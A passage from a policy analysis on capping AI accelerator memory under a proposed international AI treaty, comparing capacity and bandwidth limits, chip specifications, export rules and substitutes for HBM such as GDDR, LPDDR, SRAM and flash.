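An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing there, and it cannot have a financial stake in the seller or the buyer. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and confirms that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and packaged memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the licence application. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to ship the same chips to China from other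 countries still face a presumption of denial.

Export licensing provides a precedent for measuring memory, but it is a fairly easy case because the seller wants the licence and hands over new chips of a known model. Treaty inspectors would have to examine chips that another government owned, perhaps already running in its data centres. They would also have to worry about chips that the government had not shown them.

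The total TPP of a chip model exported to China can also be no more than half the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. TPP measures arithmetic performance, but this cap limits memory in the same proportion, because half the TPP of a given model means half the chips and half the memory. If a million H200s had gone to American customers, up to half a million could go to China, with about 70 million GB of HBM. The limit rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed total for exports.

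In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that Chinese-owned companies outside China need licences under a requirement dating from 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the products involved as accelerators above the arithmetic thresholds and the computers that contain them, and its list does not include separate HBM stacks. The December 2024 requirement for stacks depends on their destination, so ownership matters less for memory sold separately than for memory inside a finished chip.

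### The memory limit in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues use memory for another purpose, to help define which clusters should be monitored. Their draft treaty sets the monitoring threshold at sixteen H100s and calls a cluster above it a "covered chip cluster". Such a cluster has more than 15,824 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

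The first version of the draft, from November 2025, defined the cluster only by its arithmetic speed. A later revision added the memory limit, which other researchers had recommended because a threshold on arithmetic speed alone misses clusters that have a lot of memory for their speed.

Because the definition uses "or", a cluster can be covered for its memory alone. Fourteen H20s have the arithmetic speed of about two H100s, but they are covered because they hold 1,344 GB. So is a single server with eight MI325X chips, which has 2,048 GB of memory and less arithmetic speed than eleven H100s. As manufacturers put more memory in each chip, the 1,280 GB threshold will cover smaller and smaller clusters. This is useful if the agreement is meant to address how large a model a cluster can hold, but it would also add many small sites to the inspectors' list.

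Under the draft, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The draft does not specify which kinds of memory count as accelerator memory. Some accelerators have both HBM and a larger, slower pool of LPDDR, so two inspectors could reach very different totals for the same machine. The January 2026 export rule deals with a similar problem for bandwidth, and a treaty could borrow its approach.

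The draft would also let the technical body restrict the FLOP/s or memory bandwidth of chips in declared facilities, to help separate permitted inference from forbidden training. Restricting bandwidth looks poorly suited to this because it would slow decode, which the treaty is meant to allow, much more than pre-training. It would also slow the rollout stage of reinforcement learning.

### Chips, sites and countries

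A per-chip export threshold determines which chip models a company may sell. It is easy to apply because a laboratory can test a sample, and it works even if nobody knows how many chips the buyer already has. However, it doesn't limit the buyer's total, so a country that buys enough chips just below the threshold can have more memory than one that buys a few above it. This is the kind of memory limit that has a precedent in law, in the control on HBM stacks and the January 2026 rule, both of which use bandwidth.

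A per-site trigger is a threshold that determines which clusters inspectors monitor. It applies to a group of connected chips, so applying it requires knowing which chips are connected and how much memory each one has. Owners of clusters above the threshold take on duties, such as declaring the site and accepting visits, but can keep the chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That threshold measured arithmetic speed and did not include memory. The precedent for a memory-based trigger is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which uses memory capacity and which no government has adopted.

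The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of large warships each signatory could hold. No export rule or arms agreement sets a similar national ceiling for AI memory. The closest American attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited processing performance rather than memory. It would have capped exports to most countries at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau later announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Holland & Knight. The cap would have covered only new exports, not chips a country already had or made for itself.

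The draft treaty would let the executive council limit the number of AI chips made each year, which is the closest it comes to a ceiling. This would slow the growth of the total stock of chips without capping it, and the limit would be set in chips rather than gigabytes of memory.

A full memory cap would require a published definition, a laboratory test and an inventory from each government. The inventory would have to cover the memory in existing accelerators, including those at sites too small to trigger monitoring, and any stacks not yet attached to a logic die. Each government would then have to convince the other side that its inventory was complete.

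## Capping capacity or capping bandwidth

A published definition would first have to state which quantity is capped. Memory capacity is a stock, the amount of data that chips can hold at one moment. Bandwidth is a rate, like arithmetic speed. Training FLOP, which some proposals limit, are a total that grows throughout a training run. A cap on one of these leaves the other two unrestricted, and chip designers would adapt to each cap differently.

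### What each ceiling limits

A capacity ceiling limits the size of the model a chip can hold and the number of users whose KV caches fit at once. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA (2023) ran batches of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200. At one byte per parameter, the weights leave 10 GB free on the H100 and 71 GB on the H200. But a capacity ceiling doesn't limit how many people the chip serves in a day, because each user who finishes frees memory for another.

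A bandwidth cap limits how fast a model generates text. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, a decode step with memory full takes at least the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth, which is 24 milliseconds on an H100.

The two limits combine in a simple formula. Suppose a cluster has capacity C and bandwidth B, the weights take up W, and each user's cache takes up k. The memory has room for (C − W)/k users, and the cluster can take B/C steps per second, each of which yields one token per user. The most text it can produce, in tokens per second, is therefore

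(B / k) × (1 − W / C)

If the chips share the work evenly and neither the network nor the arithmetic holds them up, output is proportional to bandwidth. Capacity matters a lot when it is close to the size of the model, but little when it is several times larger. For a model with 400 GB of weights and 5 GB of cache per user, on a cluster with 1,280 GB of memory, halving the bandwidth halves the output, while doubling the capacity raises output by only 23 percent. With less than 400 GB, the model doesn't fit.

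Neither a capacity ceiling nor a bandwidth ceiling limits how long a training run may last, so a party with a small allowance can keep adding to its total FLOP by training for more years. Either ceiling restrains training only by slowing it, and how much it slows training depends on how fast the hardware attached to the permitted memory can do arithmetic.

### Nine chips compared

That amount varies by a factor of about 20 among the chips in the table below. The chips support different number formats, so the table gives arithmetic speed as TPP, without sparsity.

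| Chip | Capacity, GB (× H100) | Bandwidth, TB/s (× H100) | TPP (× H100) | Bandwidth per capacity, GB/s per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 (1.0) | 3.35 (1.0) | 15,824 (1.0) | 42 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 (1.2) | 4.0 (1.2) | 2,368 (0.15) | 42 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 (1.8) | 4.8 (1.4) | 15,824 (1.0) | 34 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 (3.6) | 8.0 (2.4) | 54,000 (3.4) | 28 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 (3.6) | 19.2 (5.7) | 140,000 (8.8) | 67 |
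| Google Ironwood TPU | 192 (2.4) | 7.4 (2.2) | 36,900 (2.3) | 38 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 (1.6) | 3.2 (1.0) | 12,500 (0.8) | 25 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 (1.6) | 1.6 (0.5) | 8,000 (0.5) | 12.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 (1.8) | 4.0 (1.2) | 8,000 (0.5) | 28 |

Most of the figures come from the makers. The 950DT's are from a speech by a Huawei executive, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The 950PR's memory figures and the B300's speeds are from Epoch AI, and the B300's capacity is eight stacks of 36 GB. The 910C's memory figures are from *SMC-AI* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a physics simulation project that used the chip. The 910C's TPP is based on the assumption that the 300 PFLOP/s Xu claims for 384 of these chips refers to 16-bit numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports throughput figures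 that imply about 1,500 TFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits, which gives nearly the same TPP.

The H20 has no datasheet that an ordinary buyer can find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a prospective customer was told only to ask the sales team. The H20's row relies on a press report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. An agreement that took its values from public specifications would also lack a datasheet for this chip.

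The H100 has the smallest memory of the nine chips, but only three of the others are faster at arithmetic. The 950PR ties with the 910C on capacity and has the lowest bandwidth. The H20 is by far the slowest at arithmetic, but it ties with the 950DT on bandwidth, ahead of the H100. One B300 counts as two 950DTs by capacity or bandwidth, but as almost seven by TPP.

Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers over three times as much arithmetic per dollar. Xu announced that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, will double the 950's capacity, bandwidth and computing power. It would then match the B300's memory capacity and bandwidth with 30 percent of its TPP.

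The arithmetic column is the most sensitive to definitions. Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s by TPP because it is especially fast with short number formats, but at 16 bits it performs 4 PFLOP/s, equal to only four H100s. The bandwidth column can also change. NVIDIA listed Rubin at 22 TB/s in a preliminary datasheet from June 2026, but its current specification lists 19.2 TB/s. A bandwidth ceiling that allowed a country 100,000 Rubins at the earlier figure would allow over 14,000 more at the current one.

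Nvidia kept the memory capacity of its 72-chip rack the same. But according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian trade site PCWPlus, it cut the capacity of its eight-chip Rubin system from 2.3 to 2 TB and the bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB/s. That is about 250 GB and 16 TB/s per chip, so knowing that a chip is a Rubin isn't enough to determine how much it should count for.

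### What 1,280 GB buys

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,280 GB of memory triggers monitoring. If that threshold were a cap, a cluster could reach it exactly with sixteen H100s, which have about 54 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, ten 910Cs with 32 TB/s, or ten 950PRs with 16 TB/s.

The three clusters can also hold the same 400 GB model with caches for the same 176 users. The H100s need at least 24 milliseconds per token, the 910Cs 40 and the 950PRs 80. By the formula above, the clusters produce at most about 7,400, 4,400 and 2,200 tokens per second, respectively. The owner of the 950PRs could still produce as much text as the owner of the H100s, but it would take more than three times as long.

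The spread is wider for training. Thirteen H20s (1,248 GB) have almost the same bandwidth as the sixteen H100s but the arithmetic speed of only two H100s. Four Rubins (1,152 GB) have the arithmetic speed of 35 H100s, measured by TPP. Scher and colleagues expect sixteen H100s to take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The Rubins would take about eleven months and the H20s about 16 years. The four Rubins perform 16,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the draft treaty would narrowly cover them through its separate arithmetic threshold of 15,824 TFLOP/s.

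### Designing for a capacity ceiling

A ceiling on capacity would leave bandwidth unlimited, so designers would look for memory with more bandwidth per gigabyte, which some existing chips already have. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB and 8 TB/s, according to CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a cloud provider's product page. The B300 has the same bandwidth with 288 GB. Most buyers today prefer the larger memory, but a country limited to 1,280 GB could have six B200s with a total of 48 TB/s or four B300s with 32 TB/s. A chipmaker could get a similar gain by ordering shorter memory stacks.

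New generations of HBM are raising bandwidth faster than capacity. In *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare twelve-layer stacks. An HBM3E stack and Micron's HBM4 stack both hold 36 GB, but the first delivers more than 1.2 TB/s and the second more than 2.8 TB/s. They explain that makers can raise bandwidth fairly smoothly with wider connections and faster signals, while capacity is getting harder to raise. A cap in gigabytes would therefore remain a meaningful limit on model size for longer than on speed, because the bandwidth available under the same cap could more than double in one generation.

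Shortages may encourage chipmakers to build chips with less memory even without a treaty. Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of its upcoming Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

A proposal from Harvard goes much further. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) begin by arguing that operators who want fast answers have to buy memory capacity they don't need. A system needs about 1,000 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte to generate a token every millisecond from a full memory. The HBM3E stack they use for comparison has 48 GB and 1,280 GB/s, or about 27 GB/s per gigabyte. An operator has to add stacks until the bandwidth suffices, and then uses less than 3 percent of their capacity.

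As a remedy, Adiletta and colleagues propose capacity-optimised HBM (HBM-CO), which keeps the stack's connection but removes some of the storage behind it. A stack's layers come in groups of four that share one interface, so further groups add capacity but no bandwidth. Each layer's memory cells are divided into banks, and only some banks have to be active at a time to reach full speed. Designers can therefore leave out whole groups of layers, banks and parts of banks. The version they favour holds 768 megabytes and delivers 256 GB/s, or 341 GB/s per gigabyte. By their model, it costs 1.81 times as much per gigabyte as HBM3E but gives five times the bandwidth per dollar. It also uses less than half the energy per bit, because the data travels a shorter distance inside the stack.

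One large logic die does not have enough edge for that many small stacks. The Harvard design therefore divides the logic into many small dies, which gives it about 600 millimetres of usable edge, compared with 60 for the H100, for the same area of silicon.

With 1,280 GB of HBM-CO, a country would have about 430 TB/s of bandwidth, eight times that of the sixteen H100s. If it also had enough logic to use that bandwidth, it could generate eight times as much text under the same capacity ceiling. Nobody makes HBM-CO yet, and the performance figures come from simulation. But the design differs only modestly from existing HBM. It was proposed for commercial reasons, and a treaty that capped capacity would give designers a stronger reason to pursue it.

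### Designing for a bandwidth ceiling

A bandwidth ceiling reverses the incentive and makes large, slow memory attractive. The 950PR already has this kind of memory, and Xu says its lower price will save customers money on prefill and recommendation systems. Under a ceiling of 54 TB/s, a country could have sixteen H100s or thirty-three 950PRs. The 950PRs would have slightly more arithmetic speed and 4,224 GB of memory, over three times as much as the H100s.

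That is a large gain for prefill and for storing bigger models, but a modest one for decode. In the example with 400 GB of weights, the 950PRs would have room for about 760 users instead of 176, but would produce only 30 percent more text, and each user would get 12 or 13 tokens per second instead of 42. Adding more memory could never raise output above B/k, the bandwidth divided by the size of one user's cache. On paper, a designer can get around a capacity ceiling by a factor of eight, but no equivalent trick works against a bandwidth ceiling, because faster memory counts for more toward it.

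High-bandwidth flash, proposed by the storage company SanDisk, could enlarge the memory further. It would stack the flash chips used in solid-state drives the way HBM stacks DRAM. Flash holds much more data than DRAM, but it responds more slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so Zhao and colleagues suggest it for weights that rarely change. In the arrangement they favour, flash and DRAM share one stack and one connection to the logic die. Adding flash would then increase capacity without increasing the bandwidth an inspector would measure at that connection.

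Operators can also get around a bandwidth cap by making better use of the bandwidth it permits. When Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s, decode used only 32 percent of the peak memory bandwidth because the calculations were too small and too scattered for the memory to reach full speed. Software or chips that fixed this could triple the output without changing the rated bandwidth. Operators can also increase output by accepting slower answers. On Huawei's 910C, Zuo and colleagues produced 538 tokens per second when each user received a token at least every 15 milliseconds, and 1,943 when they allowed up to 50 milliseconds.

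Both responses are limited, because no chip can use more than 100 percent of its bandwidth and users will wait only so long. So bandwidth is the better single quantity to cap if the aim is to limit how much work running models can do. It is a poor one for limiting pre-training, because designers could pair fast logic with slow memory and lose little performance.

### Counting stacks

An agreement could avoid both units and limit the number of HBM stacks, which inspectors could count without first agreeing on a bandwidth figure.

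The problem with counting stacks is that they differ so much in capacity and bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues describe eight memory stacks in each 910C, which works out at 16 GB and 0.4 TB/s per stack. Each of Rubin's eight stacks holds 36 GB and delivers 2.4 TB/s. An allowance of 80 stacks would cover sixteen H100s or ten 910Cs, with 1,280 GB in either case, or ten Rubins, with 2,880 GB and 192 TB/s. A party with access to the newest memory would get six times the bandwidth of a party with 910Cs from the same number of stacks, and both would have a strong incentive to build taller and faster stacks.

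Memory that doesn't come in standard stacks may also fall outside a ceiling on HBM stacks. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost type of HBM, but if Epoch AI is right that it is closer to phone memory, the ceiling might not cover the chip.

Negotiators could give each type of stack a weight, so that one HBM4 stack counted as several older ones. The weights would have to reflect capacity or bandwidth, so the agreement would in effect cap one of those. Stacks make more sense as the unit of the inventory than as the unit of the cap. Each party would declare how many stacks of each type it has, and a published table would convert those counts into gigabytes and terabytes per second.

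### Limiting the product, or limiting both

Multiplying capacity by bandwidth gives a single number that a designer can't lower by trading one for the other. TPP is also a product, so this kind of measure has a precedent. In the 400 GB example, an owner who could choose any capacity and bandwidth with the same product as sixteen H100s would do best with 800 GB and 86 TB/s, but would produce only 16 percent more text than with the H100s. A cap on the product is thus much tighter than a cap on capacity alone.

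However, the product of memory capacity and bandwidth can't be added fairly across chips. A B300 has 288 GB and 8 TB/s, a product of 2,304. Two 950DTs have the same total memory and bandwidth, but each has a product of 576, so together they count for half as much. If inspectors added up the products of individual chips, makers could halve their score by replacing each chip with two half-size ones. Taking the square root of each chip's product before adding solves this, giving 48 for the B300 and 24 for each 950DT. Inspectors could instead multiply a country's total memory by its total bandwidth, but then they would need both totals anyway.

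A limit on the product of capacity and bandwidth also permits extremes. A country could have ten times the capacity with a tenth of the bandwidth, and so hold a model ten times as large, even if it ran very slowly. If the other side fears the existence of such a model, and not just the amount of work the model does, it would want a separate limit on capacity.

Separate ceilings on capacity and bandwidth close off both of the designers' responses, because HBM-CO would hit the bandwidth ceiling and large, slow memory would hit the capacity ceiling. The drawback is that negotiators must agree on a second figure, and the two figures together favour certain chips. Ceilings of 1,280 GB and 54 TB/s suit the H100, which reaches both at once. Ten 910Cs would use all the capacity but leave 40 percent of the bandwidth unused. Only two Rubins would fit under the bandwidth ceiling, leaving more than half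 the capacity unused.

A party could fill such gaps by mixing chips. Two Rubins and five 950PRs would use 95 percent of the capacity and 87 percent of the bandwidth. The 950PRs could handle prefill while the Rubins did decode, and Huawei already divides the work this way between its two versions of the 950. Mixing would reduce the bias towards particular chips, but mainly for a country that could obtain both kinds.

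Ceilings on both bandwidth and capacity still seem the best of these options for an agreement about running models, with bandwidth as the main limit and capacity as the backup. These ceilings would not limit arithmetic speed. From the B300 to Rubin, Nvidia left capacity at 288 GB but raised TPP 2.6-fold, so an agreement that also aimed to slow pre-training would need to cap arithmetic speed as well.

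## Which kinds of memory a cap should count

A cap on capacity or bandwidth needs a definition of the memory it applies to. If it covered only HBM, a country could keep some of its models' data in other kinds of memory, several of which are already fast enough for part of the work. A rule that counted any memory a powerful chip can read quickly would be harder to get around, but it would be difficult to write without also covering servers and games consoles.

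### The substitutes for HBM

The table below gives an example of each substitute, with the H100 for comparison. Prices are for whole products because buyers rarely see a separate price for the memory.

| Memory | Example | Capacity, GB | Bandwidth, TB/s | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | About $27,500 |
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 | 1.8 | $1,999 at launch |
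| LPDDR | Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 512 | 0.8 | $9,499 at launch |
| SRAM | Groq's first chip | 0.23 | 80 | About $20,000 per card |
| DRAM bonded to logic | Jasminer X4 mining chip | 5 | 1 | Sold only in mining machines |
| Server DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 | 0.05 | Rose sharply in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth flash | One planned stack | 512 | 1.6 | None yet |

The H100 and RTX 5090 prices come from *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026), and the server DRAM and flash figures come from Ma and Patterson.

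GDDR (graphics memory) chips sit on the circuit board, so the maker needs no interposer. The RTX 5090, which uses GDDR, provides 16 GB of memory and 896 GB/s of bandwidth per $1,000, while the H100 provides 2.9 GB and 122 GB/s. Forty RTX 5090s have the same total memory as sixteen H100s (1,280 GB) and about a third more bandwidth, and they cost $80,000 at launch prices, compared with $440,000 for the H100s. Buyers pay more than the launch price during a shortage, but probably not five times more.

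Slow connections between cards limit gaming cards that use GDDR memory. A large model has to be spread across many cards, and an RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards at 63 GB/s, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of link speed on Tenstorrent's Blackhole chips, which also use GDDR. With fast links, eight chips ran a decode step for eight users 5.9 times as fast as one chip did. With links slowed to ordinary network speeds, they ran it only 2.4 times as fast, although they could hold just as much data. GDDR is therefore a good substitute for HBM when fast links connect the chips, but not in a large group of gaming cards.

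Export controls have already made GDDR more attractive in China. According to TrendForce's *CPX and Rubin Integration*, the H20's setbacks there created an opening for the RTX PRO 6000, a card with 96 GB of GDDR7, and for a special version, the 6000D.

LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, is slow per module, but many modules can easily be used together. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a 16 GB LPDDR module delivers the same 51 GB/s as a server module and uses 3 watts instead of 12. Apple reaches 819 GB/s by reading many LPDDR chips at once. LPDDR is also cheaper than HBM. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* gives an estimate of about $1.2 million for the 54 TB of LPDDR in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, or about $22 per gigabyte. HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. GDDR7 is cheaper too, at less than half the cost of HBM per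 gigabyte, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*.

SRAM is part of the logic die. It needs several transistors for each bit, so it is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip has 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only about 0.3 percent of its capacity, so holding a 70 GB model takes more than 300 Groq chips. Each Cerebras processor is a whole silicon wafer with 44 GB of SRAM. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient, because language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external DRAM.

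Designers can also put DRAM on top of the logic die instead of beside it, so that the connections use the die's whole surface and not just its edge. For example, they can build the logic into the base die of an ordinary HBM stack. Ma and Patterson say that this keeps HBM's bandwidth at a half to a third of the power, and that custom designs with denser connections could exceed that bandwidth. Stacked chips are harder to cool because they have less surface, but decode needs little arithmetic, so designers could limit the heat by running the logic slowly. An early product that stacked DRAM on logic is the Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip from 2021.

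High-bandwidth flash would hold about ten times as much data as an HBM4 stack and read it at the same speed. However, *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that flash takes about 4 microseconds to start delivering data, compared with about 0.1 for HBM. Chips can hide the delay by requesting weights before they need them. This is harder with a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the parameters for each token as it runs. *Beyond Capacity* (Kim, Jin and Kim, 2026) proposes making that selection earlier so that reading can start in time.

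Researchers disagree about whether flash could also hold the KV cache. Ma and Patterson think the constant writing would wear it out. Wang and colleagues estimate from DeepSeek's published traffic that each of its decode chips writes about 27 TB of cache a day, and that a terabyte of the most durable kind of flash could withstand 55 TB of writes a day for five years. In their simulations, adding six flash stacks raised output per accelerator 2.5-fold. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Huawei, simulated flash that held only weights. Its design met a target of 50 milliseconds per token with about a third as many accelerators as a system with only HBM. If real products come close to these results, a cap that ignored flash would allow more than twice the intended output.

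### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Slow memory becomes much more useful when an operator runs prefill and decode on different chips. The prefill chip sends the finished KV cache over the network to the decode chip.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, receives a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Huawei's 950PR performs 1,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, so the arithmetic takes at least 280 milliseconds. Reading the weights from its memory at 1.6 TB/s takes 44 milliseconds. The 950DT's faster memory would cut the reading to 18 milliseconds, but the answer would start no sooner because the arithmetic would still take 280 milliseconds. In decode, the faster memory makes the 950DT two and a half times as fast for a single user.

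Huawei therefore loses little by giving its prefill chip, the 950PR, cheaper memory and keeping scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is not HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic for HBM. The timing also fits, because Huawei was mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when its Chinese supplier CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. The memory may be LPDDR, or CXMT may have designed a custom memory for the chip. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up about half of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026, so Huawei is already substituting other memory for HBM on a large scale.

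In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 and about 2 TB/s of bandwidth. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* gives its peak speed as 30,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, 20 percent above the ordinary Rubin, and its planned release as the end of 2026. But by spring 2026 the chip had disappeared from Nvidia's presentations, and Tom's Hardware suggested in *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* that SRAM chips based on Groq's technology were replacing it.

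Nvidia has since revived the project with HBM4 instead of GDDR7. According to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited by 李 in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, it plans to start production in the first quarter of 2027 with 168 GB of HBM4 in each chip. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* also reports the change. The new version would therefore count under an HBM-only cap. Nvidia apparently thinks HBM is worth its cost even for prefill, which suggests that GDDR is not an equal substitute. But Nvidia chose HBM without a cap in place, and a limit on HBM would give it a strong reason to bring back the GDDR design.

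The amount of inference work a country could move to uncounted prefill chips depends on how people use the models. Kuo estimates that processing prompts and building caches make up more than half of all inference work. The share may be lower for agents, which repeatedly use the same long text. In about 357,000 coding-agent steps that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the median step added 875 new tokens to about 119,000 already in the cache, then generated 214. An operator that keeps the cache has to run prefill only on the 875 new tokens.

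### Offloading to server memory and storage

The owner of an accelerator can also keep part of a model in server DRAM or on a solid-state drive and fetch it as needed. The usual connection between an accelerator and its server carries 63 GB/s, about a fiftieth of the H100's memory bandwidth. With half of a 70 GB model in server DRAM, fetching takes more than half a second per token, so a single user gets fewer than two tokens per second. Requests in a batch share each transfer, which makes this arrangement more practical for work that isn't urgent, such as generating training data overnight.

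A cleverer method leaves the weights in server DRAM and has the server's processor do the arithmetic on them. KTransformers, open-source software from Tsinghua University, did this in 2025 with a compressed version of DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. A server with two processors and one 24 GB gaming card generated about 11 tokens per second for one user. That is faster than most people read, but very slow for an agent that generates thousands of tokens before it acts. Such a server can also serve few users at once.

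Solid-state drives are far worse for decoding. In simulations by Oliveira and colleagues, an accelerator with high-bandwidth flash decoded 1,205 times as fast as one that kept its surplus weights on solid-state drives, and 2.2 times as fast as a group of accelerators that held everything in HBM. Decoding was therefore roughly 500 times slower with the drives than with HBM.

Offloading works much better for the caches of idle users. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the median coding session in Jiang and colleagues' data needs 22.6 GB of cache at its longest. The operator can move that cache to server DRAM while the user is away and bring it back in about 0.4 seconds. An HBM cap would therefore limit how many conversations an operator can serve at once, but would hardly limit how many it can keep open.

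### SRAM chips in late 2026

SRAM chips came closer to the mainstream in 2026. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to use Groq's technology, and the resulting product entered full production in August 2026, according to Wheatley's *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (2026). CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that a rack holds up to 256 of the chips and handles decode while Rubin chips process the prompts, and that the first customer is the cloud company Nebius. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in stages through 2028.

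These are large commitments, but the installed base of SRAM chips is probably still small. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts graphics processors at roughly 80 percent of accelerator revenue, and much of the rest goes to Google's and Amazon's chips, which also use HBM. An agreement signed today could leave out SRAM chips and still cover nearly all of the world's capacity, but the exemption would give every party a reason to buy more of them.

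Neither capacity nor bandwidth measures these chips well. Each Groq 3 chip has 0.5 GB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth, so a full rack counts as 1.6 H100s by capacity and about 11,500 by bandwidth. CBINEWS reports that the system wrote 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, while an H100 could reach at most 108 for one user. At one byte per parameter, reading the weights 3,400 times per second takes about 105 TB/s. Holding the model takes 62 chips with a combined 9,300 TB/s, so one user's answer uses about 1 percent of their bandwidth. The chips work in turn, each on its own part of the model, while the others are idle or serving other users. A separate limit on the number of SRAM chips, or on their arithmetic speed, would make more sense than counting them as H100 equivalents.

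### Four ways to define what counts

An agreement could define the memory it counts by technology, place, performance or bandwidth per area. The table shows how many gigabytes would count under each rule in five hard cases. The last case is a hypothetical accelerator with four 48 GB stacks of HBM4 and four 512 GB stacks of flash.

| Case | Only HBM | Same package as the logic | Readable at 1 TB/s or more | Above 2 GB/s per mm² |
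|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR | Probably 0 | Probably 128 | 128 | Probably 0 |
| Groq's first chip | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| RTX 5090 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | 0 | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerator with flash | 192 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2,240 |

Counting only HBM is the simplest rule for inspectors, who would deal with three large makers and a few smaller ones. But it leaves out more than nine tenths of the memory in the flash accelerator. It also leaves out the 950PR, unless the other side holds Huawei to its own description of that chip's memory as a type of HBM. A maker could also change its stacks just enough to fall outside the published HBM standards.

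Counting all memory in the processor's package gives an inspector something physical to look for. But a designer can avoid the rule by moving the memory a few centimetres, onto the circuit board. The original Rubin CPX had its GDDR7 there, as PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of* notes, so none of its 128 GB would have counted. Apple puts the Mac Studio's LPDDR in the processor's package, so this desktop computer would count as having more memory than six H100s.

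A performance rule counts memory by how fast the chip can read it, whatever the memory is called and wherever it sits. A threshold of 1 TB/s gives sensible results for the 950PR, the gaming card and the flash accelerator, and inspectors could measure the speed by running a test program on the chip. The threshold is hard to choose, though. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre chip with 48 GB of GDDR, reads at 0.86 TB/s and would not count, but lowering the threshold to include it would come close to including the Mac Studio, which is only slightly slower. Nvidia's Rubin can also read LPDDR attached to a neighbouring processor at close to 1 TB/s. Including that memory would add about 750 GB to each Rubin's 288 GB, so the agreement would have to specify whether it counts.

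The rule based on area, which borrows its threshold from the US export control on HBM, would define stacked memory well but do little to prevent the use of substitutes. It would cover new kinds of stacked memory whatever their makers called them, including flash stacks about the size of HBM. But memory that spreads the same bandwidth over more space stays below the threshold. The 950PR's memory would fall below it if it covered more than 800 square millimetres, not much more than the 605 that the H100's five stacks take up. The RTX 5090's sixteen memory chips provide about 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre. The rule would also need an exception for the small SRAM caches in ordinary processors, many of which exceed the threshold.

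### The cost of a broad definition

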